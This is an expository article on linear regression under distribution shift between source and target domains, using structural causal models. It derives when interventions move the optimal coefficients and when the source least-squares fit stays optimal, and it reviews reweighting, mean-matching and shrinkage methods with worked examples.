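# Linear prediction under causal interventions: adapting regression coefficients from source to target domains, and when the source fit is already optimal

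## The setting: two domains, one causal model, different interventions

Linear regression predicts an outcome Y as a weighted sum of measured covariates X. An analyst chooses the weights that minimize squared prediction error on past records, which contain both X and Y, and then applies them to new cases, which contain only X. The usual guarantees hold when the past records and new cases come from the same probability distribution. Domain adaptation deals with the case where the past (labelled) records come from a source domain and the new cases come from a target domain with a different distribution.

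Hospitals are a standard example. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) studied 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases on three continents. They predicted creatinine and lactate, two blood values that signal kidney and circulatory trouble. At a children's hospital in China, all the outside data were about as useful as records from 100 of the hospital's own patients. For five of the general databases, the outside data were as useful as records from 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. Their explanation is that a regression uses both causal effects and associations that depend on local treatment policy. For example, vasopressor drugs raise blood pressure everywhere, but they are also associated with higher mortality because clinicians give them to the severely ill, and this association varies with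 each hospital's policy.

Switching instruments causes the same problem in a cleaner form. In *When few labeled target data suffice*, Ha and Chen (2025) used 80 corn samples, each measured by three near-infrared spectrometers. A sample's moisture is the same whichever machine measures it. Yet a least-squares regression fitted to spectra from one machine had mean squared errors of 0.079 and 0.060 on the other two, compared with 0.020 and 0.018 for regressions fitted to 56 labelled spectra from each of those machines.

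Not every source fit needs correcting. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that a model simply trained on source data often beats methods built on causal reasoning in realistic benchmarks. To tell whether a fit needs correcting, we need a description of how the domains differ.

### Shared equations and interventions

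A linear structural causal model is a set of linear equations, one per variable, each giving that variable from its direct causes plus a noise term. Chen and Bühlmann (2020), in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, write it for d covariates and an outcome as

X = B X + b Y + ε_X

Y = ωᵀX + ε_Y

The matrix B contains the effects of the covariates on one another, the vector b contains the effects of Y on the covariates, and the vector ω contains the causal coefficients, which are the effects of the covariates on Y. The equations must have exactly one solution for each draw of the noise, which is guaranteed if no variable causes itself, directly or indirectly. Unlike a table of correlations, the equations also describe interventions, since changing one equation leaves the others unchanged.

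An environment is one of several domains that share B, b and ω and differ by an intervention. An additive intervention adds a term a, independent of the model's noise, to one or more equations, so that ε_X becomes ε_X + a. If a is constant, the intervention is a mean shift, as when a spectrometer's baseline is slightly too high. If a is random, it adds variance, and a random shock that reaches several variables at once also adds covariance between them. Chen and Bühlmann also consider a variance shift that multiplies the noise by a factor. This can increase or reduce a variable's noise, whereas an independent additive shock cannot reduce it.

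The interventions described so far leave B, b and ω unchanged, but real disturbances may change them. Chen and Bühlmann say that their theory does not apply when B changes between domains. Ha and Chen treat changes to the noise, to B and to b as separate kinds of shift. They tested the idea on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a controllable lamp and several light sensors. A weak stray light over one sensor shifted its readings but appeared to leave their linear relation to the lamp setting much the same. A strong stray light over another sensor changed the relation. The additive model is therefore an approximation, and in that device it was more accurate for small disturbances than for large ones.

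### Causal, anticausal and mixed prediction

Prediction is causal when the covariates are causes of the outcome (b = 0), anticausal when they are its effects (ω = 0), and mixed when some are causes and others are effects. Using a gene's DNA sequence to predict how a cell will splice it is causal. Predicting the moisture of corn from its spectrum is anticausal, since the water in the corn determines how it absorbs light. A doctor who judges the chance of skin cancer from risk factors and symptoms makes a mixed prediction.

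*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) brought this distinction into machine learning. Its central assumption is that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect carries no information about the distribution of the cause, so either can change without the other. In causal prediction, where X causes Y, a change in the distribution of X therefore gives no reason to expect a change in the relation of Y to X, and extra covariates without outcomes provide no information about that relation. In anticausal prediction, where Y causes X, the distribution of Y given X depends on both the distribution of Y and the mechanism from Y to X. It changes when either changes, and the distribution of X provides clues about it. The paper supports these claims with arguments and a reanalysis of earlier experiments, without theorems, and considers the simple case of one cause,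 one effect and no hidden common cause.

Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf (2015), in *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, extended the idea to several sources. They distinguished four situations by the direction of the arrow between X and Y and by whether the mechanism along it changes or only the distribution of the cause. Each situation needs a different way of combining the sources. Chen and Bühlmann expressed such situations as linear equations, so that one can calculate a method's target error and compare it with the error without adaptation.

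### What the analyst has from the target

The source supplies labelled data in every version of the problem. The versions differ in what the target supplies.

| From the target | Usual name |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Domain generalization |
| Covariates without outcomes | Unsupervised domain adaptation |
| A few labelled cases | Supervised domain adaptation |
| Covariates without outcomes, and a few labelled cases | Semi-supervised domain adaptation |

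With no data from the target, the analyst can only prepare for a range of possible targets. With unlabelled target covariates, the analyst can estimate the target mean μ_t and covariance matrix Σ_t of X and compare them with the source values μ_s and Σ_s, but has no direct information about Y in the target. *An Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Domain Adaptation in Gaussian Causal Models* (2026) treats this second case as a missing-data problem, for a linear model with Gaussian noise and a known causal graph. Its method re-estimates the equations for the target from the source data and the target covariates together, then fills in each missing outcome with its expected value given what is observed.

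A single source gives only one joint distribution of X and Y, so the analyst needs several sources to see which relations have changed between environments. Even then, the analyst can only assume that the same relations will change in the target.

How many target labels count as "a few" depends on how much the domains differ. Londschien and colleagues plotted prediction error against the number of labelled target patients. With the fewest patients, the outside model predicted best unchanged. With more, refitting it on the local patients worked better, and with more still, a model trained only on local patients was best. For most of their general databases, the local model became the best option somewhere between 10,000 and 50,000 patients.

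### The cost of a wrong slope

The target risk of a linear predictor with slope β and intercept β₀ is its mean squared error in the target:

R_t(β, β₀) = E_t[(Y − β₀ − βᵀX)²]

For a given slope, the best intercept is the one that makes the average error zero, β₀ = E_t[Y] − βᵀμ_t. Substituting it leaves only deviations from the means. With c_t for the vector of covariances between X and Y in the target, the risk becomes

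R_t(β) = Var_t(Y) − 2βᵀc_t + βᵀΣ_tβ

Setting the derivative to zero gives the slope of the target optimum, β_t = Σ_t⁻¹c_t, provided that Σ_t is invertible. Now replace c_t by Σ_tβ_t and complete the square. The excess target risk, which is the risk of β minus the risk of the target optimum, is

R_t(β) − R_t(β_t) = (β − β_t)ᵀ Σ_t (β − β_t)

The source fit is ordinary least squares on source data, with slope β_s = Σ_s⁻¹c_s. Substituting β_s for β gives its excess target risk. Coefficient errors increase this risk more in directions where the target covariates vary widely than in directions where they hardly vary, so two slopes equally far from β_t can have very different target risks. Unlabelled target covariates are enough to estimate Σ_t but not β_t, which depends on target outcomes through c_t.

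An error of δ in the intercept adds δ² to the risk. In an anticausal example with three covariates from Chen and Bühlmann, a mean shift leaves the best slope unchanged but moves the best intercept from −0.8 to 0.8. The unadjusted source fit then has a target risk of 2.60, compared with 0.04 for the optimum, and the intercept error accounts for the whole difference of 1.6². Correcting the intercept requires the target mean of Y, which unlabelled data do not provide. An analyst who assumes that this mean has not changed can use E_s[Y] − βᵀμ_t as the intercept.

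### No guarantee without a link between the domains

Suppose the analyst has perfect knowledge of the source domain and of the target distribution of X, and assumes nothing else. Consider two possible targets with the same Σ_t, one with optimal slope γ and the other with −γ. The available data are identical in both cases, so any method returns the same β. Its two excess risks sum to 2βᵀΣ_tβ + 2γᵀΣ_tγ, so at least one of them is γᵀΣ_tγ or more. This is all the variance of Y that a linear predictor could have explained, and a constant prediction that ignores X has no greater excess risk. Since γ can be arbitrarily large, the possible excess risk is unbounded. According to Ha and Chen, a limited number of target labels does not in general remove this problem, even with unlimited source data and unlimited unlabelled target data.

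At one extreme they describe, Y has no effect on the covariates in any source but does in the target, and the source data are useless for prediction. At the other, all the distributions coincide, so a source record is as useful as a target record. Between these extremes, the usefulness of the source data depends on how one assumes the source and target are related.

One option is to assume that the source and target distributions are close under some distance measure. Kostin and colleagues object that guarantees based on this assumption can become uninformative when the shift is large but confined to a few mechanisms, such as when one of ten sensors is replaced.

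A second option is to make an assumption directly about how the regression coefficients change, which requires no causal knowledge. Ha and Chen cite work by Bastani and by Li and colleagues in which the difference between β_t and β_s is sparse, for instance nonzero in only a few coordinates, so a modest number of target labels is enough to estimate it. One can also assume that the coefficients change little overall, as Londschien and colleagues do when they refit a linear model on local patients with a penalty on the squared distance from the source coefficients.

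Ha and Chen prefer to make assumptions about the process that generates the data rather than about the regression coefficients. The analyst specifies which equations the intervention changes, then calculates the resulting change in the coefficients. They argue that people often know something about the process but almost nothing about the coefficients. For example, when an image loses resolution or the lighting changes, it is hard to say which coefficients should change, or by how much.

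The causal assumption and the assumption of sparse coefficient changes can agree. In one light-tunnel experiment, Ha and Chen reversed the influence of one sensor on another, and most of the least-squares coefficients stayed close to their source values while a few moved visibly. Assuming sparse changes would have been right in this case because of where the intervention fell, but a disturbance elsewhere in the system can shift many coefficients at once. The causal assumption is more informative when it is correct, but it is also a substantial one because, as Kostin and colleagues stress, source data alone cannot establish which relations will still hold in the target.

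### Two measurements of one quantity

A small model is enough to make the later results concrete. Let Y have mean zero and variance 1, and let two gauges measure it:

X1 = Y + e1

X2 = Y + e2

The errors e1 and e2 have mean zero and variance 1, and Y, e1 and e2 are independent. This is anticausal prediction with B = 0, b = (1, 1) and ω = (0, 0). Each reading has variance 1 + 1 = 2. The two readings share only Y, so their covariance is 1, and so is the covariance of each with Y:

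Σ_s = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], c_s = (1, 1)

The source coefficients satisfy 2β₁ + β₂ = 1 and β₁ + 2β₂ = 1, so β_s = (1/3, 1/3), and the intercept is zero. The fit's source risk is Var(Y) − β_sᵀc_s = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

In the source, least squares has error variance 1/3, lower than that of the plain average of the gauges, which has slope (1/2, 1/2), error (e1 + e2)/2 and error variance 1/2. The excess-risk formula gives the same difference. The slopes differ by (1/6, 1/6), and (1/6, 1/6) Σ_s (1/6, 1/6)ᵀ = 1/6 = 1/2 − 1/3. Least squares does better because it pulls extreme readings, which are probably in part extreme errors, back towards the mean of Y. How far it should pull them depends on the variances of Y, e1 and e2, which an intervention on the noise can change.

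If all the variables are Gaussian, a second model produces the same source data. Let X1 and X2 be causes, with covariance matrix Σ_s, and let Y = X1/3 + X2/3 + ε, where ε is independent of them and has variance 1/3. In Ha and Chen's general conversion, a regression with slope β corresponds to an anticausal model with b = Σ_sβ/Var(Y). Here b is (1, 1) and the error covariance is the identity matrix, as in the gauge model. With other noise distributions, it is sometimes possible to infer the causal direction from the data, as Schölkopf and colleagues explain, but in the linear Gaussian case no source sample, however large, can distinguish the two models. They differ only under intervention, where disturbing the first gauge changes Y in the second model but not in the gauge model.

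## How interventions move the best coefficients, and when the source fit stays optimal

The same formula gives the best slope under intervention for the gauge model and its causal twin, the second model with the same source data. It holds when the interventions are additive and act on the covariates without changing the equation or the noise of Y. The noise terms of X and Y may be correlated, which allows for hidden common causes.

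### The best slope in each environment

In environment e, the intervention adds a shock a_e to the covariates' equation, X = B X + b Y + ε_X. Substituting Y = ωᵀX + ε_Y and solving for X gives

X = M(ε_X + b ε_Y + a_e), with M = (I − B − bωᵀ)⁻¹

The matrix M contains only structural coefficients, so it is the same in every environment. Now take the covariance of X with the noise of Y. The shock is independent of ε_Y and drops out, which leaves the residual covariance

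K = Cov(X, ε_Y) = M[Cov(ε_X, ε_Y) + b Var(ε_Y)]

Nothing on the right depends on e. Since Y = ωᵀX + ε_Y, the covariance of X with Y in environment e is Σ_eω + K, and multiplying by Σ_e⁻¹ gives the best slope:

β_e = ω + Σ_e⁻¹K

The causal coefficients ω and the residual covariance K are the same in every domain. An intervention moves the best slope only by changing the covariance matrix of the covariates.

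The result that K is constant comes from *Causal Dantzig* (Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2017), which proves it for additive interventions, allowing hidden variables and causal cycles, and uses it to estimate ω. The paper calls this property inner-product invariance, meaning that for each covariate X_k, the mean of X_k(Y − ωᵀX) is the same in all environments. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives much the same argument but writes out the hidden variables and assumes that no environment intervenes on them directly.

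The full prediction also needs an intercept. The mean of Y in the target is ωᵀμ_t + E[ε_Y], so the target optimum is

ωᵀx + KᵀΣ_t⁻¹(x − μ_t) + E[ε_Y]

The first term gives the effect of the covariates on Y, and the second gives the best linear prediction of Y's noise from the covariates. In *Generative Invariance*, García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2024) build their predictor on this expression and assume directly that K is constant, which includes additive interventions as a special case. The remaining error variance is Var(ε_Y) − KᵀΣ_t⁻¹K. When X and ε_Y are Gaussian, adding independent noise of that variance to the prediction reproduces the joint distribution of X and Y in the target.

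This expression also shows when the causal coefficients alone predict well. Predicting with ωᵀx and a correct intercept gives an excess target risk of KᵀΣ_t⁻¹K. If the target adds large shocks in every direction, Σ_t⁻¹ and the excess risk are both small, because the covariates then carry little information about ε_Y. If the target resembles the source, the excess risk can be large. In the gauge model, ω is zero, and ignoring the gauges raises the error variance from 1/3 to 1.

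### What the residual covariance contains

In causal prediction without hidden common causes, b = 0 and the noise terms are uncorrelated, so K = 0 and ω is the best slope in every environment.

In anticausal prediction, ω = 0 and Y consists entirely of its own noise. K is then the covariance between X and Y, and the best slope is Σ_e⁻¹K. Shocks to the covariates change their covariance matrix Σ_e but not K. For the two gauges, K = (1, 1).

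With hidden confounding and no effects of Y among the covariates, K = M Cov(ε_X, ε_Y). The slope then has a causal part, which does not change, and a confounded part, which changes with Σ_e. Mixed prediction has the same two parts even without hidden variables, because an effect of Y contains the noise of Y. Multiplying by Σ_e⁻¹ spreads this contribution over all the coefficients, so the coefficient of a cause of Y can also change.

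Measurement error is a less obvious source of residual covariance. Suppose Y = 2X + ε, and the analyst sees X only with an added error that has the same distribution in every domain. If X and the error both have variance 1 in the source, the best slope on the measured covariate is 1, half the causal effect. If X has variance 3 in the target, the best slope there is 1.5. The formula gives the same values with ω = 2 and K = −2. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that inner-product invariance still holds in general under errors of this kind. The coefficient on a cause of Y can therefore need correction even without confounding if that cause is measured with noise.

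K stops being constant when the intervention reaches the hidden common cause itself. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2024), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, study this case with a hidden variable E that enters X through a matrix Δ and Y through a vector γ. The best slope in environment e is then

β_e = ω + (E_e[XXᵀ])⁻¹ Δ E_e[EEᵀ] γ

The vector Δ E_e[EEᵀ] γ replaces K, and it changes with the second moments of E. The paper's example uses European regions, with economic output as the outcome and covariates that include institutions, literacy and urbanization. An analyst with data from rural regions wants to predict output in urban ones, and urbanization may well affect both the other covariates and the outcome.

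The difference from an ordinary additive shock matters even with a single covariate, because the same change in the covariate's variance can raise or lower the best slope. Let X = E + W and Y = ωX + E + U, where E, W and U are independent and E and W have variance 1. Then X has variance 2, K is 1, and the best slope is ω + 1/2. Now suppose the variance of X doubles to 4 in the target. If an independent shock causes the increase, K is still 1 and the best slope falls to ω + 1/4. If an increase in the variance of E causes it, K rises to 3 and the best slope rises to ω + 3/4. An intervention on Y also changes K when Y affects the covariates, because it changes the variance of ε_Y. What follows assumes that K is constant.

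### The condition for leaving the source fit alone

Write δ = β_s − ω for the non-causal part of the source slope. By the formula above, δ = Σ_s⁻¹K, so K = Σ_sδ. Substituting this into the target slope gives

β_t = ω + Σ_t⁻¹Σ_sδ = β_s − Σ_t⁻¹(Σ_t − Σ_s)δ

The two slopes coincide exactly when (Σ_t − Σ_s)δ = 0. As for the intercept, the source fit uses E[ε_Y] − δᵀμ_s, whereas the best intercept for the same slope in the target is E[ε_Y] − δᵀμ_t. The error is δᵀ(μ_t − μ_s). Putting both errors into the risk formula gives the excess target risk of the source fit:

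[δᵀ(μ_t − μ_s)]² + δᵀ(Σ_t − Σ_s) Σ_t⁻¹ (Σ_t − Σ_s)δ

Neither term can be negative. The source fit is therefore the target optimum if and only if

(Σ_t − Σ_s)δ = 0 and δᵀ(μ_t − μ_s) = 0

This condition can hold in several ways. If there is no residual covariance, δ is zero and the covariates may shift in any way. If the covariates have the same means and covariances in both domains, the source fit is optimal for any δ, even if their distribution has changed in other ways. If neither holds, the shift must not affect the non-causal part of the fit. When the target differs from the source by one added shock, this means that the shock never changes δᵀX.

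*Optimization-based Causal Estimation from Heterogenous Environments* (2021) contains an example of such a miss. Y equals 2X1 + 1.5X2 plus noise of variance 1, and a third covariate X3 is half of Y plus noise of variance 1. The causal coefficients are (2, 1.5, 0), but least squares gives (1.6, 1.2, 0.4) because X3 carries information about the noise of Y. Three environments differ in how widely X1 and X2 vary, yet the least-squares slope is the same in all three. The least-squares coefficients differ from the causal ones by δ = (−0.4, −0.3, 0.4). A unit increase in X1 alone raises Y by 2 and hence X3 by 1, so δᵀX changes by −0.4 + 0.4 = 0. Changes in X2 cancel in the same way. Causal estimation fails here because these environments cannot separate the causal coefficients from the least-squares ones. For prediction, the source fit needs no correction as long as the shocks hit only X1 and X2,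 but it would need one if a shock hit X3.

A pure mean shift leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, so the source slope stays optimal and only the intercept can be wrong. The loss of 1.6² in Chen and Bühlmann's anticausal example is the term [δᵀ(μ_t − μ_s)]². How to correct the intercept depends on the causal direction. Under the present assumptions, the mean of Y changes by ωᵀ(μ_t − μ_s). In anticausal prediction this change is zero, so an analyst can safely keep the source mean of Y and recompute the intercept from the target means of the covariates. If some covariates cause Y, the same correction can introduce an error.

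The gauge example has ω = 0, so δ is the whole source slope (1/3, 1/3). Consider a shock that pushes X1 up and X2 down by the same random amount u, with variance v. It adds v to both variances and subtracts v from the covariance. Multiplying this change by (1/3, 1/3) gives zero, and any mean shift of the form (m, −m) also cancels. The source fit stays optimal however large v and m are, because the prediction depends on the sum of the two readings, which the shock does not touch. Other shifts do not cancel:

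| Change in the target | Target slope β_t | Target risk of the source fit | Target risk of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| X1 up and X2 down by the same amount | (1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| X1 reads 1 too high throughout | (1/3, 1/3) | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| Independent shock of variance 1 on X1 | (1/5, 2/5) | 4/9 | 2/5 |
| Error variance 3/2 on X1 and 1/2 on X2 | (2/11, 6/11) | 1/3 | 3/11 |

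In the last row, one gauge has become worse and the other better, but the source fit's error is still exactly 1/3. An analyst who checked the fit against target outcomes would see no deterioration, even though a predictor that gave more weight to the better gauge would have an error of 3/11. The source fit's own error therefore doesn't show whether the fit is still optimal. In the causal twin, where both covariates are causes of Y, none of these changes to the covariates would alter the best slopes or intercept.

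### How a correction can do harm

Chen and Bühlmann give a causal example in which adaptation is much worse than using the source fit unchanged. Y is the sum of two covariates plus noise of variance 0.2, and a third covariate has no influence on it. All three covariates have mean 1 in the source and −1 in the target, with variance 0.1. There is no residual covariance, so least squares on source data gives the slope (1, 1, 0) and intercept 0. Its target risk is 0.200, which equals both the noise variance and the risk of the target optimum.

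They compare this with domain invariant projection (DIP), which is least squares under a matching constraint. Here the constraint requires the average prediction to be the same in source and target. Since all three means move by the same amount, the coefficients must add up to zero. The closest slope to (1, 1, 0) that satisfies this is (1/3, 1/3, −2/3), with intercept 2. Its target risk is 16.333. (The article prints one target shift and this intercept with the opposite sign, but its risks follow from the values given here.)

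The distorted slope accounts for only 0.133 of that figure. The mean of Y changed from 2 to −2 because its causes shifted, but the constraint holds the average prediction at 2. This is wrong by 4 in the target and adds 4² = 16 to the risk. The target optimum violates the constraint. Matching predictions across domains makes sense when the covariates have shifted but the outcome has not. Causal prediction is the standard case in which the outcome shifts too.

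### Finite samples when the linear model is correct

So far the source fit has been the exact least-squares solution for the source distribution. In practice, an analyst estimates it from n records. Could target covariates improve that estimate even if the source and target slopes are identical?

Statisticians study this question under the name covariate shift, which means that the distribution of X changes but the distribution of Y given X does not. If Y is also a linear function of X plus independent noise, least squares aims at the right coefficients in both domains. The estimation error still matters more in some targets than in others. With noise variance σ², Hou and Zheng (2026), in *Target-Aware Linear Regression Under Distribution Shift*, give the expected excess target risk of least squares, up to terms smaller than 1/n, as

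(σ²/n)[1 + tr(Σ_tΣ_s⁻¹) + (μ_t − μ_s)ᵀΣ_s⁻¹(μ_t − μ_s)]

Without a shift, the bracket equals d + 1, the number of fitted coefficients including the intercept, which is 3 in the causal twin of the gauge model. A shock of variance 1 on X1 raises it to 3⅔, and moving the mean of X1 by 3 raises it from 3 to 9. The fit is less certain where the source had few records, and the target may lie there.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that no other method can avoid this loss, up to a constant factor. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters under which the observed outcomes are most probable, and for linear regression with Gaussian noise it is ordinary least squares. Their result covers a broad class of models. It uses the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely data from a domain determine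 the parameters; for linear regression with unit noise variance it is E[XXᵀ]. Write I_S and I_T for the matrices in source and target. For large enough n, the excess target risk of maximum likelihood on source data alone is, with high probability, at most a constant times

tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) log(d/p) / n

where p sets the permitted probability of failure. In the other direction, every estimator has some parameter value, within any given ball that meets their conditions, at which its expected excess risk is at least tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n). This lower bound holds for fixed covariate distributions, so it applies even to an analyst who knows both of them exactly. Maximum likelihood is therefore minimax optimal here, meaning that its worst case is about as good as any method's worst case can be.

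The trace measures how hard a given shift is. If the d covariates are standard normal in the source, and in the target have mean α and variance τ² in each direction, the trace equals ‖α‖² + τ²d. With ten covariates, unchanged variances and a mean shift of length 5, it rises from 10 to 35. The source fit becomes less accurate, but the remedy is more source records or target labels, rather than a different use of the same records.

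A constant factor leaves some room for improvement, and an analyst who can bound the size of the coefficients in advance can use it. Lei, Hu and Lee (2021), in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*, assume ‖β‖ ≤ r and look for the estimator with the smallest worst-case target risk among those that are linear in the observed outcomes. Suppose that the source and target second-moment matrices have the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues s_i and t_i. The solution is to compute the least-squares slope and multiply its component in direction i by

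max(0, 1 − λ/√t_i)

where λ solves (σ²/n) Σ_i (1/s_i) max(0, √t_i/λ − 1) = r². The worst-case risk is (σ²/n) Σ_i (t_i/s_i) max(0, 1 − λ/√t_i), compared with (σ²/n) Σ_i t_i/s_i for least squares.

For instance, let σ²/n = 1 and r = 1, which is a very noisy problem, with s = (1, 1) and t = (4, 1/4). Then λ = 1. The estimator halves the coefficient in the first direction, where the target varies widely, and sets the second to zero, because the target varies little in that direction and errors there hardly matter. The worst-case risk is 2, compared with 4.25 for least squares. As n or r grows, λ goes to zero and the estimator approaches least squares, in agreement with Ge and colleagues.

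When the two matrices share their eigenvectors, or the target covariates vary in only one direction, this estimator's worst-case risk is at most 1.25 times the best achievable by any method, linear or not. When the matrices do not share eigenvectors, the best linear estimator has no closed formula, but it can be found by convex optimization. In simulations with 50 covariates and 2,000 source records, it predicted better than ridge regression, the usual shrinkage method, and its advantage tended to grow with the difference between the two matrices.

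The gain depends on judging estimators by their worst-case risk. Lei and colleagues also found that if the coefficients come from a normal distribution with variance r² in each direction, the linear estimator with the lowest average target risk is ordinary ridge regression with penalty σ²/(nr²), which does not depend on the target matrix. Unlabelled target covariates therefore don't help an analyst who accepts this distribution, provided the linear model is correct.

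### Reweighting when the true relation is curved

Source-only least squares may no longer be optimal in the target if the relation between X and Y is stable but not linear, because the best linear approximation depends on where the covariates lie. Let Y = X² plus noise. If X is uniform between 0 and 2 in the source, the best slope is 2. If X is uniform between 1 and 2 in the target, the best slope is 3, although the curve is the same. More source data would not fix this, because the fitted slope would converge to 2.

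Importance weighting corrects this by giving each source record the weight w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x), the ratio of target to source covariate density. The weighted average of squared errors is an unbiased estimate of the target risk. In the example, records above 1 receive weight 2 and those below 1 weight 0, so the weighted fit approaches the best slope for the target domain but discards about half the data.

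The loss of data is a drawback of weighting in general too. Lei and colleagues show that the variance of the weighted estimator depends on w(x) multiplied by the sum of the noise variance and the squared approximation error, so a few records with large weights can dominate it. Ge and colleagues prove that in some misspecified problems, maximum likelihood converges to the wrong predictor and its weighted version converges to the right one. They also construct a case in which weighting is minimax optimal. This optimality result is weaker than their result for correct models, which covers every problem that meets their conditions. Their analysis of weighting also requires a bounded density ratio. When the model is correct, their bound for the weighted estimator is at least as large as the bound for the unweighted one.

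Reweighting does not correct for residual covariance. If the gauge model is Gaussian, the mean of Y given the readings is exactly linear in the source domain, with slope (1/3, 1/3). Reweighting changes how often each pair of readings occurs but not this relation, so the weighted fit keeps that slope even when a shock on X1 has moved the target slope to (1/5, 2/5). Dharmakeerthi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their model with a shifting hidden cause. Reweighting helps when a fit poorly approximates a stable relation, but in these cases the relation itself has changed.

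Two recent methods are designed to reduce the variance of reweighting. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) computes the weights from a lower-dimensional summary of the covariates that keeps everything relevant to Y. Records with the same summary get the same weight, which averages out variation irrelevant to the prediction. For a fixed summary, the leading term of the expected excess risk is strictly smaller than with ordinary weights, under a condition that rules out degenerate cases. The benefit depends on having such a summary, which the method has to learn from labelled source data.

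The other method is for analysts who don't know whether the linear model is correct. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) raise the density ratio to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 gives least squares and 1 gives full importance weighting. They fit the regression for a grid of powers and average the fits, using the source data and the unlabelled target covariates to choose the proportions. If the linear model is wrong, the excess target error of their average approaches that of the best average of the same fits. If it is correct, least squares has the lowest error of all such averages, as the Gauss–Markov theorem would suggest, and a penalty that grows with the sample size concentrates the chosen proportions near it. Both results assume a bounded density ratio that the analyst can estimate accurately enough.

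They tested the method on US birth records, using labelled records from 2016 to predict birth weights in 2024. In each random draw, they measured how much each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method. With 50 source records, the average gap was 0.0103 squared kilograms for the averaged fit, 0.0112 for least squares and 0.0142 for full importance weighting. With 200 records, the gaps were 0.0005, 0.0009 and 0.0010. Averaging was best at every sample size they tried, but the differences are small, and least squares beat full importance weighting each time. In their simulations with a curved relation, least squares also did well when records were few and outcomes noisy. Stronger weighting became more competitive as the noise fell and approximation error mattered more.

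### Known target distributions of the outcome

An analyst may be able to learn the outcome's distribution in the target population from a census or a disease registry, even though these sources do not link individual outcomes to covariates. Hou and Zheng ask how much this information helps when the linear relation is stable and correctly specified. They assume that the target distributions of X and of Y are known and normal.

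The known mean of Y determines the intercept once the slope is given. The known variance restricts the slope, because

Var_t(Y) = βᵀΣ_tβ + σ²

This is a single equation for d unknown coefficients. The simplest of three proposed methods, the two-stage estimator, fits least squares, then multiplies the slope vector by one factor so that the variance of the predictions satisfies this equation, and finally sets the intercept to match the mean. Moment matching imposes the mean and variance restrictions during fitting. The hybrid estimator adds them to the least-squares criterion as penalties. It has the lowest error of the three but takes longer to compute.

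With uncorrelated covariates of variance 1 and no shift, the expected squared error of the slope, in units of σ²/n, is d for least squares and

d − 1 + σ²/(2‖β‖²)

for the first two methods. They improve on least squares when σ² < 2‖β‖², and do worse when the noise is stronger than that. The gain is at most about one coefficient's worth of error, whatever the number of covariates, so it matters little when d is large. For the two-stage estimator this has a simple explanation: a single scaling factor can correct the length of the slope vector but not its direction.

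Knowing the mean can reduce the error more. In an experiment with three covariates, a source mean at squared distance 3 from the target mean, and noise variance 2, least squares had an excess prediction error of 7, in units of the noise variance divided by the number of source records. The formula for the two-stage estimator gives about 2.3. Four units of the reduction come from not having to extrapolate the intercept from the source to the target. With 1,000 source records, the excess error falls from about 0.014 to 0.005, on top of the noise variance of 2, which no method can remove.

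Hou and Zheng tie the average target prediction to the actual target mean of Y, a restriction the true predictor satisfies. The mean restriction that failed in Chen and Bühlmann's causal example tied it to the average source prediction instead, and the true predictor violated it. Hou and Zheng's guarantees still depend on a stable slope. Suppose an analyst applies the two-stage method to the gauges after a shock of variance 1 on X1, knowing that Y still has mean 0 and variance 1. Rescaling shrinks both coefficients from 0.333 to 0.309 and lowers the target risk from 0.444 to 0.432. The optimal coefficients give the undisturbed gauge twice the weight of the other and have a risk of 0.400. The method can't reach them because it multiplies both coefficients by the same factor, which keeps them equal.

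## Matching means and covariances between source and target

In Chen and Bühlmann's causal example, forcing the average prediction to agree across domains raised the target risk from 0.200 to 16.333. The same constraint can help in anticausal prediction. If every covariate is an effect of Y, so that ω = 0, and the intervention acts only on the covariates, then the mean and variance of Y and its covariance K with X are the same in source and target. Only the distribution of the covariates differs, and unlabelled target data show how. An estimator can avoid the directions in which the covariates have shifted, or keep those directions and change their weights.

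### Mean matching as constrained least squares

DIP with mean matching takes the first route. It solves

minimize E_s[(Y − β₀ − βᵀX)²] subject to βᵀμ_s = βᵀμ_t

Write Δ = μ_t − μ_s for the shift in the covariate means, so that the constraint becomes βᵀΔ = 0. The solution is

β_DIP = β_s − [β_sᵀΔ / (ΔᵀΣ_s⁻¹Δ)] Σ_s⁻¹Δ

The subtracted term makes the prediction insensitive to the shift at the lowest possible cost in source accuracy.

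Sample means are noisy, so with finite data Chen and Bühlmann replace the constraint with a penalty. They minimize

(1/n) Σ_i (y_i − β₀ − βᵀx_i)² + λ(βᵀx̄_s − βᵀx̄_t)²

where x̄_s and x̄_t are the sample means of the covariates. With λ = 0 this is the source fit, and as λ grows it approaches the constrained solution. Without target outcomes, an analyst cannot choose λ by checking predictions on the target. Chen and Bühlmann suggest the largest λ for which the source error stays below twice that of the source fit, and they acknowledge that the factor of two is arbitrary.

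### The target risk of mean matching

Chen and Bühlmann's main theorem on DIP gives its exact target risk when the intervention is a mean shift. Let σ_Y² be the variance of Y, Ω the covariance matrix of the covariates' noise, and u = a_s − a_t the difference between the constants added to the covariates' equations in the two domains. The noise terms of the covariates may be correlated with one another, but not with Y. Define

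S = σ_Y² bᵀΩ⁻¹b

L = σ_Y² (bᵀΩ⁻¹u)² / (uᵀΩ⁻¹u)

S is the signal-to-noise ratio of the best combination of covariates, and L is the part of it that a predictor loses if it must ignore the direction of the shift. The target risks are then

| Predictor | Target risk |
|---|---|
| Target optimum | σ_Y² / (1 + S) |
| Source fit | σ_Y² / (1 + S) + (σ_Y² bᵀΩ⁻¹u)² / (1 + S)² |
| DIP with mean matching | σ_Y² / (1 + S − L) |

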